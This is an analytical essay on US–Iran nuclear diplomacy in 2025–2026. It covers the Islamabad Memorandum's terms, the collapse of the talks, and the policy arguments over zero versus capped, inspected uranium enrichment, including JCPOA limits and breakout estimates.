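American accounts contradict this. In an interview broadcast on Fox News the following day, Witkoff included zero enrichment among Trump's conditions. In March, after the war had begun, he told the same channel that the Iranian negotiators had opened by asserting an "inalienable right" to enrich, and that he and Kushner had replied that Trump claimed an equal right to stop them. Other American officials said Iran had turned down an offer of free reactor fuel, which would have made little sense unless Iran was to stop making its own.

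The accounts may differ partly because the two men were describing different things. Araghchi spoke of what the Americans had requested in one week's session. Witkoff, in February, spoke of the president's conditions, which his team might have held without presenting them to Iran that week. His March account is harder to reconcile with Araghchi's because it describes an argument over enrichment at the negotiating table, although that argument could have taken place at another session. Each man also had a reason to shade his account. Araghchi was trying to show that a deal was near, and could not easily admit at home that he was discussing a demand Iran called unacceptable. Witkoff, by March, was explaining why diplomacy had failed. Neither government has published a record of the talks, and it remains unclear what the Americans asked for.

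On 19 February, Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to make a deal. The United States and Israel attacked nine days later, on 28 February, shortly after Oman's foreign minister said that Iran had agreed to keep no stockpile of enriched uranium. The first strikes killed Khamenei.

After a ceasefire in early April, Vice President JD Vance led an American delegation to Islamabad that reportedly asked for a twenty-year suspension of enrichment. Iran would still have had no enrichment during that time, but the proposal was a retreat from Witkoff's "ever again". By June, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), the talks had narrowed to limits on enrichment, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. "Limits" could mean a cap or a long pause, so the list does not show that Washington had accepted a working enrichment plant.

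### The Islamabad Memorandum

The two governments finished a memorandum of understanding in mid-June. Its fourteen paragraphs, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), deal mostly with ending the war, reopening the Strait of Hormuz and lifting sanctions. Paragraphs 8 and 9 contain the main nuclear terms.

Paragraph 8 opens with a familiar pledge, that Iran "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". It turns next to the uranium that Iran already has. The parties agree to resolve "the disposition of stockpiled enriched material" through "a mechanism that will be mutually agreed upon", on the same schedule as the removal of sanctions, with "the minimum methodology to be down blending on site" under IAEA supervision. (Down-blending means diluting enriched uranium with uranium that contains less uranium-235.)

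The memorandum settled only that Iran would at least have to dilute the stockpile, with inspectors present. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that American officials stressed this point when they read the draft to reporters. The word "minimum" left room for the United States to ask for more, such as export. The phrase "on site" suited Iran, which refused to let the material leave. The memorandum's paragraph on the stockpile does not specify a dilution level, which matters because uranium diluted from 60% to 20% would still have had about 90% of the enrichment work for a bomb done, compared with 64% at 3.67%. It also gives no date, since the schedule for sanctions was itself still to be negotiated.

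The text contains much less on enrichment. The parties "agree to discuss the issue of enrichment", along with other agreed matters related to Iran's "nuclear needs", on the basis of "a satisfactory framework being agreed upon in the final deal". They acknowledge that the nuclear issues are critically important and undertake to address them immediately.

This text was weaker for Iran than the interim agreement of November 2013, in which the six powers accepted that a final settlement would include an enrichment programme and left its size to be negotiated. In 2026 Iran obtained only an agreement to discuss enrichment, and that discussion could end in a ban. But a government committed to zero enrichment would not normally agree to discuss it in connection with the other side's nuclear needs, and the paragraph contains no American demand that Iran stop enriching. Each side could sign without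 giving up its position, much as Iran and the Europeans had done in Paris in 2004.

Under paragraph 9, pending the final deal, Iran "will maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program", while the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region. Iran's obligation depended on what it was doing in June 2026, which nobody outside the country could check. If the bombing had stopped all enrichment, as American and Iranian officials had both indicated, maintaining the status quo meant continuing not to enrich, and Iran would in effect have accepted the suspension that it refused to accept by name. The clause could also preserve conditions that Washington disliked, since inspectors had no access to the bombed sites and the 60% uranium was still wherever Iran had put it. The paragraph does not specify whether clearing rubble or repairing a hall would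 count as a change.

Sources disagree on the date of signature. Some give 17 June, when Trump signed during a dinner at the Palace of Versailles and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed afterwards in Tehran. Iran Watch and Xinhua date the text to 18 June. The time difference may explain this, because Tehran is an hour and a half ahead of Paris in summer and a late dinner in France would have run past midnight in Iran. The 60-day limit was counted from 18 June, so it fell on 17 August.

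### Why the 60 days ran out

Paragraph 3 allowed "maximum 60 days" for the final deal, extendable if both sides agreed. Delegations held technical talks at Bürgenstock in Switzerland on 21 and 28 June. By most accounts, the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Araghchi says fighting resumed earlier, 15 days after the June agreement, which would be in the first days of July.

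Under the memorandum's terms, such a breakdown was enough to end the nuclear talks. Paragraph 13 said that negotiations on the final deal would begin only once the parties had started to carry out five other paragraphs, and would continue only while they kept doing so. Those five covered the end of military operations, the American naval blockade, safe passage for shipping, waivers for Iranian oil exports, and Iran's frozen money. When ships came under fire in the strait and the United States resumed its blockade, the condition for discussing enrichment was no longer met.

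Vance blames Iran for the failure of the June agreement. In *Transcript of US Vice President Vance interview in Alaska* (Bogage, 2026), he called the agreement "very simple" and said that Iran would open the strait, the United States would lift its blockade, and the two would discuss the nuclear programme. He said Iran could not even refrain from shooting at commercial ships, which he attributed to people in Tehran who wanted to sabotage a deal. His summary omits much of what Iran had been promised, including oil waivers, access to frozen funds and a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction. Araghchi treats the episode as a reason to distrust any new agreement. In a November interview with an Iranian state newspaper, he asked what a deal would be worth if someone broke it within two months and fighting resumed.

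Sixty days would have been little time to reach a deal even with calm at sea. Iran and the six powers took 20 months to get from the interim agreement of 2013 to the JCPOA, and they had already agreed that Iran would enrich. In 2026 the negotiators first had to settle whether it would, and what would happen to a stockpile that no inspector had seen for a year. Xinhua reported that the two sides failed to make enough progress while tensions rose, and it is probably right to name both causes.

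Bogage (2026), in *Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*, reported that Vance brokered a provisional peace agreement in September that "quickly fell apart". During the UN General Assembly that month, Iran offered to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks in return for the lifting of sanctions, the release of its assets and an end to restrictions on its oil exports. The United States refused, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump offers Iran path to nuclear deal while keeping up military pressure* (2026).

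### "Something meaningful"

While campaigning in Alaska on 5 October 2026, Vance told Reuters that if the Iranians wanted to show that they were not building a weapon, "they would do something meaningful on their enrichment capacity". He added that the United States had not so far seen a long-term commitment to do that. Headlines said he had called for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity, but his own wording was vaguer, and the word "reduction" came from Reuters.

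Al-Monitor raised the possibility that Vance was retreating from zero enrichment in a final deal, and the interview offers some support for this. Vance objected specifically to uranium enriched to 60%, which he said had no use in energy production, and told Iran "don't build highly enriched fuel". A government that objects only to highly enriched uranium could accept a plant that makes reactor fuel. Vance also had an easy chance to say that Iran must not enrich, as Witkoff had said repeatedly in May 2025, but he did not say it.

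Al-Monitor also suggested that Vance might instead have been describing early steps towards ending the war, with the final terms left for later. The question he was answering supports this reading. Bogage had asked how Iran could show that it did not want a bomb in a way that would help the United States wind down its operation. Vance replied by describing a sign of good faith that Iran could give. He added that Washington would "trade actions for actions" and would do nothing in exchange for promises.

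Elsewhere in the same interview he came close to restating the zero-enrichment demand. He said that the enrichment facilities "have been destroyed" and that the United States would ensure Iran could not rebuild them. He described the deal Trump would accept as one in which the Iranians "commit to not rebuilding their nuclear program". If the plants are gone and Iran may not replace them, it cannot enrich. It is also hard to see how Iran could reduce a capacity he had just declared destroyed, unless he meant surviving centrifuges or the undamaged part of some other site.

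In a third view, published in an Al-Monitor column that week, his remarks were an opening for diplomacy, backed by military pressure. This view concerns his tone and is compatible with either account of the terms. Overall, the interview is weak evidence of a change in what Washington would finally accept. It does show that a senior official was willing to discuss enrichment as a matter of degree, although the administration had publicly said it would tolerate none.

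Reports in November conflicted. Early in the month, unnamed sources told the press that the United States and Iran were close to a preliminary understanding under a plan from Qatar and Pakistan. The plan would have limited Iranian enrichment to 3.67%, the limit set in the JCPOA and the figure Witkoff gave in April 2025. On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) relayed an Al Arabiya report citing one senior source, who said the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Those terms would go further than the June memorandum, which required only dilution and left enrichment to be discussed. Neither report names an official, so neither is strong evidence against the other.

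### Iran's answer in November

Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave Tehran's first response to Vance, saying that Iran would neither halt enrichment nor hand over its uranium (Benari, 2026, *Iran's nuclear chief*). On 15 November the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, was asked whether Iran might suspend or reduce enrichment to get an agreement. News agencies reported that he refused both, but Sputnik quotes him only as saying "No", and that Iran was extremely far from that stage and was not discussing any nuclear details. The Egyptian newspaper فيتو (2026), in *إيران*, gives a fuller reply, in which he said that Iran would not give up its right to enrich and that the NPT guaranteed that right. Its headline adds that Iran would not lower enrichment levels.

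Iran has often refused to give up a right to enrich while bargaining over how much it enriches, as it did in 2013. Araghchi left room for such bargaining less than a week after Baghaei spoke. In the newspaper interview reported on 21 November, he said that a fair formula on enrichment was possible as part of a wider agreement. He was also willing to negotiate over the 60% uranium, provided it stayed in Iran. Baghaei's refusal is best read as Iran's position while the war was unresolved, since Iran has said several times that it will not discuss its nuclear programme until the conflict is over and the blockade lifted.

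That order of events was a main obstacle. In Araghchi's version, reported by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *伊朗外长：浓缩铀不会被运出国，仍对外交持开放态度* (2026), the United States would first carry out its commitments, the strait would then reopen, and talks on a final agreement would start. He said that the Islamabad Memorandum was no longer valid but that the American commitments under it still stood. Washington was unlikely to accept a division that favoured Iran in this way. If the memorandum has lapsed, Iran is also free of paragraph 9, its only written undertaking since the war began to leave its nuclear programme as it was. Rubio had already called Iran's demands unacceptable and "really not realistic", according to Xinhua's *Rubio says little progress in diplomacy with Iran* (2026).

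### The position in early December 2026

By then the United States was losing interest in an agreement. In late October or shortly before, Vance had written to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to suggest direct talks on the war and the nuclear programme. Araghchi called the letter positive but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 12 November, nine days after midterm elections in which the Republicans did badly, Trump announced that he had told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. He wrote that the United States did not need a deal because it had Iran's money and "their Strait". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) took this to mean that he did not plan to pursue an agreement, but judged that he was also unlikely to escalate because he would face opposition in both parties.

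Trump went further on 1 December, telling reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Xiong, 2026, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*). He said Iran had not done what it was supposed to do. Meanwhile, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was pressing for more military action.

Araghchi answered within the week, in a milder tone than in November. At a conference in Doha on 5 December, he said that some of the two sides' demands overlapped and called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In an interview reported the next day, he said that Iran had never left the table. The United States could earn Iran's trust, he said, either by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking smaller steps that would let the two sides begin technical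 discussions of those demands. The second option was a shift in emphasis, because it did not require Washington to meet all the demands first. At the same time, Iran's naval commander was saying that the strait remained closed and that his forces would break the American blockade.

Washington therefore has no current offer on enrichment at any level, including zero. Its remaining position is Vance's statement that the United States will ensure Iran cannot rebuild. This is a demand for zero enrichment that does not need Iran's signature, but American forces would have to enforce it. Enforcement depends on knowing what Iran is doing. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and asked for access to count the material. Analysts at the Arms Control Association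 presume that the agency is worried about Iran moving some of it towards the enrichment plant in the same complex, which inspectors have yet to visit.

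## The case for allowing no enrichment

Israel's government uses "zero enrichment" to mean that Iran should dismantle its centrifuges as well as switch them off. In February 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were still meeting, Benjamin Netanyahu said that any deal must send all enriched uranium abroad and leave Iran unable to make more. He wanted "not stopping the enrichment process, but dismantling the equipment and the infrastructure", DW reported. Eight years earlier, he had welcomed Pompeo's twelve demands with the words "No enrichment, tough sanctions and Iran should get out of Syria", according to The Washington Times (2018).

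In Congress the position is mainly Republican. In a letter to Trump on 14 May 2025, every Republican senator except Rand Paul said that Iran "must permanently give up any capacity for enrichment" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts Leads Letter Backing President Trump’s Call for Full Dismantlement*, 2025). Jewish Insider (2025) reported that 177 House Republicans, 80% of the party's members there, sent an almost identical letter. A month later, during the June war, nine House members from both parties made the same demand in a letter, according to JNS's *No deal with Iran allowing regime to enrich uranium*.

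Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, have argued the case at greatest length. Together, these texts yield an argument of roughly this form:

1. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.
2. A cap on such a plant therefore works only if Iran keeps its word, or if other governments notice a breach and act in time.
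3. Iran hid its nuclear work for years, so its word is not enough.
4. Any limit will loosen as Iran bargains for more.
5. Iran could buy its reactor fuel abroad, as most countries with nuclear power do.
6. If Iran may enrich, its neighbours will insist on enriching too.
7. Therefore Iran should have no enrichment plant.

Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The premises suggest that a cap on enrichment would be dangerous, but the choice between a cap and a ban also depends on whether Iran would accept a ban and keep to it.

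### A fuel plant as a weapons plant

Andrea Stricker, a non-proliferation specialist at FDD, makes the technical argument in *Any Iranian Enrichment Gives Tehran a Path to Nuclear Weapons* (2025). She writes that Iran could go from 3.67% to weapons grade whenever it chose, and quotes Marco Rubio as saying that from 3.67% "it only takes a few weeks to get to 20 percent". She also cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium within a month if it kept its low-enriched stock and more than 13,000 advanced centrifuges.

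In February 2026 the United States was reportedly considering an Iranian request for "token" enrichment, perhaps to only 1 or 1.5%. In FDD's *Reported U.S. Demands on Iran Fall Short of Eliminating Tehran’s Threat* (2026), Stricker and FDD's chief executive, Mark Dubowitz, objected that once a country has the plant, "escalation is a political decision, not a technical hurdle". They wrote that even 1% takes about half the effort of reaching weapons grade, but that figure is too high. Enriching natural uranium to 1% takes about 18% of the work, to 1.5% about 36%, and to around 2.2% half, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

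The mistake does little harm to FDD's case, because FDD objects to keeping Iran's centrifuges running and its engineers in practice, and is not worried about the 1% material itself. Most power reactors could not use that material, so a plant limited to 1% enrichment would mainly maintain Iran's equipment and expertise.

The one-month estimate is weaker support for allowing no enrichment, because it assumes the uranium and centrifuges Iran had in May 2025, far more of both than the JCPOA allowed. With a small plant and no enriched stock, Iran would need more than a year. Inspectors might also catch the attempt. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that before the June 2025 war the IAEA regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants and would have detected a move to weapons grade. But Iran was by then only days from a bomb's worth of material, so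 detection would have left little time to respond. Relying on inspections therefore works for a small programme with a small stockpile, but poorly for the one Iran had built.

Vance claimed in May 2025 that no country has a civil nuclear programme with its own enrichment plants that could reach 90%. Stricker quotes him with approval, but her article lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as other countries that enrich uranium and have no nuclear weapons. They too could reconfigure their centrifuges to make bomb material. Stricker replies that none of them produces highly enriched uranium or is under IAEA investigation. This distinction is fair, but it concerns the governments rather than their centrifuges, and a ban justified by the technology alone would also require Japan to close its plant.

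### What Iran concealed

The case against allowing Iran in particular to enrich rests on its record of hiding nuclear work. Iran was building the Natanz plant without telling the IAEA when an opposition group exposed it in 2002. In 2003 Iran admitted to inspectors that it had tested centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran, using uranium gas it had imported in 1991 and never declared. It disclosed the Fordow plant to the agency in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France made it public.

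A decade later, inspectors began finding man-made uranium particles at sites that Iran had never declared. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of these sites had belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

Iran has a partial defence. When it began building Natanz, its safeguards rules did not require it to report a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. It later agreed to report plants as soon as it decided to build them, but said in 2007 that it no longer applied that rule. The IAEA replied that a state cannot drop such a rule on its own. The defence concerns only the reporting of plants, so it does not excuse Iran's failure to declare uranium.

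Advocates of zero enrichment argue that Iran should not have the means to break its promises. Iran Watch's *Towards a Successful, Comprehensive, and Enduring Negotiated Solution with Iran* says any future deal must ensure "the absence of any fissile material production capability". In FDD's *8 Reasons Why the U.S. Must Maintain a Ban* (2025), Dubowitz, Stricker and two colleagues explain how a permitted enrichment plant could help Iran run a secret one. Iran would keep factories that make centrifuge parts and staff who know how to use them, and foreign suppliers would be freer to sell it equipment.

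But a government willing to cheat on a cap might also cheat on a ban. Iran was still building Fordow after the Security Council had ordered it to stop all enrichment-related work. FDD would answer that it wants Iran's equipment destroyed, which a Security Council resolution could not accomplish. That difference matters, but Iran would still have its engineers, and someone would have to confirm that it had handed over every machine. The senators argued that inspectors could not verify any deal that allowed enrichment because they had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, but this also makes a ban harder to verify.

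The six powers that signed the JCPOA knew about Natanz and Fordow but concluded instead that Iran needed tighter inspection. An article from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues that the deal proved zero enrichment was not needed to build confidence. Iran did keep to the limits while the United States was in the deal, but that lasted only a little over two years, too short a time to show how Iran would have behaved as the limits began to expire.

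### Whether limits get argued upwards

Dubowitz and Stricker think small concessions on enrichment lead to large ones. They say the 2013 interim agreement prepared the way for the JCPOA by conceding "token enrichment", and that such temporary concessions gave Tehran permanent leverage.

The details of those two agreements do not fit this account well. The 2013 interim deal let Iran enrich to 5% with roughly 10,000 centrifuges running, which was more than a token amount. Iran's negotiators then accepted tighter limits in the 2015 JCPOA, which lowered the enrichment level to 3.67% and cut the number of running centrifuges by about half.

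FDD has a better case over a longer period. In 2005 the Europeans proposed a deal that allowed no enrichment, and ten years later they accepted thousands of centrifuges, with limits that would eventually expire. The main change in between was the size of Iran's programme, which grew while the Security Council was demanding a halt. This history could support either an enforced early ban or an early cap that might have kept the programme small.

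The senators, quoting Trump, made a related claim that the JCPOA let Iran "reach the brink of a nuclear breakout". Iran exceeded the deal's limits in 2019, a year after Trump left it. In the foreword to a plan that FDD (2025) published that March, Dubowitz replies that most of the expansion came after Joe Biden took office and relaxed the pressure. The largest advances, including enrichment to 60%, did come then, but Iran had returned to 20% in early January 2021, while Trump was still president. Neither date supports the idea that negotiation weakened the cap, because Iran broke the limits after Washington had stopped honouring the deal.

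FDD is more persuasive on how long a deal would last. Dubowitz and Stricker call January 2029, when Trump's term ends, "the ultimate sunset to all deals", because Iran might then face a president less willing to use force. A future president could also relax a ban, but Iran would need longer to rebuild dismantled plants than to expand working ones.

### Countries that buy their fuel

Stricker counts 23 countries that run nuclear power programmes on imported fuel and do not enrich. Iran's only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. She infers that a country that insists on enriching when it does not need to must want its centrifuges for another purpose.

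The economic half of this argument has good evidence behind it. Menton (2026) writes in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that most states have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it, and that buying does not raise the same suspicions. The inference about motive is less secure. Sina Azodi, who teaches Middle East politics at George Washington University, told the Stimson Center that Iran insists on enrichment because of nationalism and its past experience with foreign suppliers. But a government could want an enrichment plant both for those reasons and to have the option of building a bomb.

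Most other countries that import nuclear fuel have chosen not to enrich uranium but have not signed away the option. Their example suggests that Iran could manage without an enrichment plant, but it does not show that a permanent legal ban would be normal.

### The gold standard

The United States has tried to make such bans more common. Under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, a country needs an agreement with Washington before American companies can sell it reactors and certain nuclear materials. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing. American officials and legislators call this commitment the "gold standard", and they often use the term to include adopting the Additional Protocol as well.

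Supporters of zero enrichment also argue that allowing it in Iran would set a bad precedent. Washington asks its friends to do without enrichment. If it accepts a plant in Iran, which broke the rules, those friends will ask why they face stricter terms than an adversary, and several countries may end up close to a bomb. In 2018 a writer in the Atlantic Council's *Trump's Plan B for Iran* complained that the JCPOA had given Iran's programme "an international stamp of approval". FDD's analysts name Turkey, Egypt, South Korea and Vietnam as countries that might demand the same treatment.

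However, the United States never applied this standard to all its partners. Menton finds that only the agreements with the Emirates and Taiwan meet it, out of 26 now in place. The agreement with Vietnam, which entered into force in 2014, does not. Washington insisted on a binding renunciation from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and those talks stalled, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

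Saudi Arabia is the most important test. Its energy minister said in 2023 that it wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including low-enriched uranium for its own use and for export. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* records repeated Saudi declarations since 2011 that the kingdom would match Iran's capabilities. In his best-known statement, from 2018, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman set a narrower condition than Iran having a fuel plant. He said that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb.

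After more than a decade of talks with Saudi Arabia, Washington dropped its two main conditions, and the two countries' energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026. The terms described in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) are very different from those of 2009.

| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Given up permanently | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
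| Level | None | Up to 5% in a plant using American technology, or up to 20% after another study |
| Inspection | Additional Protocol | Extra IAEA checks, but only at sites of US–Saudi cooperation |
| Way out | May seek new terms if a neighbour gets better ones from Washington | May enrich alone or with another partner after ten years if the study is negative, according to *The Wall Street Journal* |

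One option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff could not learn how the centrifuges work. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak from such a plant and that the Saudi government could seize it.

Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material" under the agreement and that approval depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Neither condition is in the text. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, saw no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia soon, because "they don't even have a nuclear reactor yet". As of 3 December 2026, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, though the incoming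 Democratic Congress could hinder its implementation.

### Whether other countries followed Iran

The evidence that Iran's enrichment leads others to enrich is thin. The Emirates gave up enrichment three years after Iran resumed it. In 2015 Ed Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him his country no longer felt bound by that promise. The Emirates has still not built an enrichment plant. All five countries on Stricker's list had enrichment technology before the JCPOA, and no others have joined them since. Defenders of American policy could reasonably reply that this is partly because Washington refuses to share the technology.

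South Korea has moved closer to enrichment. Trump dropped America's long-standing opposition in November 2025, and the two governments are negotiating over the scope of a programme that would use no American technology. But South Korea has many reactors to fuel and a nuclear-armed neighbour, so its interest is easy to explain without reference to Iran.

Saudi Arabia is the best example for the precedent argument, although the timing fits poorly. An opinion article in The Hill had predicted that restoring the UN prohibition on Iranian enrichment would weaken Saudi Arabia's drive to match Iran. The prohibition returned in September 2025, when Iran's main plants were already in ruins. Two months later the United States and Saudi Arabia announced the framework for their agreement, and Saudi Arabia later won a possible route to enrichment while the United States was demanding that Iran have none.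 Years of Iranian enrichment may well have hardened the Saudi position, but the Saudis did not give up their own demand when that enrichment ended.

The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* suggests that Iran's wartime attacks across the region in 2026 will also lead some of its neighbours to consider a nuclear deterrent. A ban on enrichment would address that motive only if those neighbours believed Iran could no longer build a bomb.

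The precedent can now work in Iran's favour. Senator John Barrasso, a Republican who signed the 2025 letter, warned that the Saudi deal could make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). Iranian negotiators can ask why they should stop for twenty years if Saudi Arabia might have a plant much sooner. FDD has a consistent answer because it wants to deny the technology to "both friend and foe", but the Trump administration cannot easily give that answer. *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026), a Washington Examiner commentary that FDD republished, attacked the Saudi agreement too.

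### A final demand or an opening bid

Some advocates would accept nothing less than zero enrichment. Stricker writes in *Trump must secure Iran's irreversible nuclear dismantlement or resume strikes* that the United States and Israel should be ready to bomb Iran again if it refuses. She also rejects a moratorium, because Iran could keep its equipment and wait for Trump to leave office. Senator James Lankford, another signatory of the letter, said that Iran should not enrich uranium, "not now, not ever". Pompeo took the same position in 2018, when he promised to keep up the pressure "until we achieve the outcomes that I set forward today", according to The Iran Primer's *Pompeo Issues Demands for New Iran Deal*.

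People who want zero enrichment only as an opening bid are harder to identify, since admitting it would weaken the bid. Behnam Ben Taleblu of FDD came close to describing the congressional letters as serving that purpose when he said, in FDD's *Congressional Republicans Back Full Dismantlement of Iranian Nuclear Program* (2025), that they would help the president by playing the "bad cop" in the talks. But he also called enrichment on Iranian soil the "original sin" of the 2015 deal, so he evidently wanted the tactic to produce zero enrichment rather than a better cap.

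Trump's position has to be inferred from what his negotiators did. The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* took their written proposal of May 2025 as a sign of flexibility. In February 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, they asked for a full, permanent ban, yet they were also reported to be weighing the request for token enrichment. On 11 June 2026 Netanyahu's office said that Trump had promised a final agreement that would include "the dismantling of enrichment infrastructure", according to Space War's *Trump vows US-Iran deal to include enriched material removal*. Within about a week, Trump signed a memorandum that committed Iran only to discuss enrichment. Netanyahu plainly wants zero enrichment, while Trump has treated it more like a demand he might relax.

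## The case for limited enrichment under inspection

Most supporters of limited enrichment, including William Burns, agree with its opponents that zero enrichment would be safer. On 2 April 2015, the day negotiators announced the outline of the JCPOA, Burns (2015) argued for limits in *The Fruits of Diplomacy With Iran* because Americans "can't wish or bomb away the basic know-how" that Iran had acquired. But he thought they could restrict the programme for a long time, inspect it more intensively than any other, and stop Iran from enriching to weapons grade.

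This premise alone does not favour a cap, because Iranian engineers would keep their knowledge under either arrangement, and under a ban they would at least have no working plant in which to use it. But some danger would remain even under a ban, so the two camps disagree about how to manage the risk, which neither policy would eliminate.

Einhorn (2014) had made a fuller version of this argument a year earlier in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, after leaving the State Department. He argued that Iran could rebuild, given time and political will, even if it dismantled every plant and exported all its enriched uranium, but that other governments could still influence whether its leaders chose to make a bomb. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its organised weapons research in 2003 and had not decided to build a bomb, but had kept the option open. Einhorn wanted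 an agreement that would deter Iran from building one. Inspectors would have to detect any move towards a bomb early, other governments would need enough time to intervene, and Iran's leaders would have to expect a harsh response.

Einhorn treated these conditions as partial substitutes. If Iran expected quick detection and severe punishment, a shorter breakout time might be enough. His case therefore depends heavily on enforcement, which he said would rest mainly on policies outside the agreement. Someone who doubts that future presidents will act can accept all his technical claims and still prefer a ban.

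Einhorn also thought Iran's real need for enriched uranium was small, since any power reactor it might build and fuel itself was at least 15 to 20 years away. He thought this made a bargain possible, because a plant small enough to satisfy the six powers could still supply Iran's research reactors. Supporters of zero enrichment conclude from the same small need that Iran needs no plant.

The Arms Control Association made a similar case on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's bombing began. It argued that nobody can erase what Iran has learned, so the United States has to decide how much risk it can tolerate. It considered a small, closely inspected enrichment programme tolerable and expected that demanding zero enrichment would wreck the talks.

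A year later, with Iran's main plants in ruins, the Association's non-proliferation director accepted a temporary halt to enrichment in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (Davenport, 2026). An American official had suggested that the final deal would include a suspension lasting several years. Davenport welcomed this as a retreat from a permanent ban, which she called "not necessary for an effective agreement". She thought that suspending enrichment and diluting the 60% uranium would make it much harder for Iran to build a bomb quickly. The suspension would be stronger still if Iran also froze centrifuge research and production and limited uranium mining. Afterwards, Iran could enrich to reactor grade if it showed a practical need and accepted closer inspection.

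Davenport was relying on early reports of the Islamabad Memorandum, which in the end contained no explicit suspension. Because of the bombing, a cap in 2026 would also mean letting Iran rebuild an enrichment industry rather than shrinking a working one, as in 2015. That is harder to defend, and a suspension would postpone the choice of whether to allow it.

### How the JCPOA limited enrichment

Burns described the method as "more eyes on less material in fewer places". The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reproduces the agreement in full. The agreement's enrichment limits ran from 16 January 2016, so they would have expired on the dates below.

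| Subject | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Working centrifuges | 5,060 IR-1 machines, all at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | January 2031 |
| Fordow | No enrichment, enrichment research or nuclear material | January 2031 |
| Testing advanced centrifuges | Single machines and small cascades, with no enriched uranium kept | Looser from mid-2024, when Iran could test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s; ten-year limits end in January 2026 |
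| Building advanced centrifuges | None for future production | From January 2024, up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year without rotors; complete machines from January 2026 |

The cap on the number and type of centrifuges limited how much enrichment Iran could do in a year. At roughly one separative work unit (SWU) each, 5,060 of Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuges could do about 5,000 SWU a year, slightly less than the 5,400 needed to make a significant quantity from natural uranium. Iran moved roughly 13,000 surplus machines into monitored storage, according to Einhorn's August 2015 Brookings essay, *Debating the Iran nuclear deal*.

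The stockpile limit stopped Iran from doing much of that work in advance. The 300 kg limit was for the gas compound, which contained 202.8 kg of uranium. Enriching that uranium to 90% would have yielded about 7.6 kg, a little over a quarter of a significant quantity. At full output, the permitted centrifuges could have reached the limit in about ten weeks, so Iran had to run them slowly or keep disposing of the surplus.

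A limit on the stockpile's weight would have meant little without a limit on its enrichment level. If the same 202.8 kg had been enriched to 20%, Iran could have turned it into about 45 kg at 90%, enough for one and a half significant quantities. Einhorn pointed out in 2014 that different combinations of centrifuges and material could produce the same breakout time. The negotiators chose a number of centrifuges near the top of his suggested range of 2,000 to 6,000 and combined it with a very small stockpile. American officials put the resulting breakout time at a year or more for the first decade.

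The ban on uranium at Fordow made a military response more credible, because a plant inside a mountain is harder to destroy. Iran kept 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, but most were to stand idle and the rest were to separate isotopes of other elements. These terms were stricter than Einhorn's own proposal, which would have let Iran test advanced centrifuges at the site.

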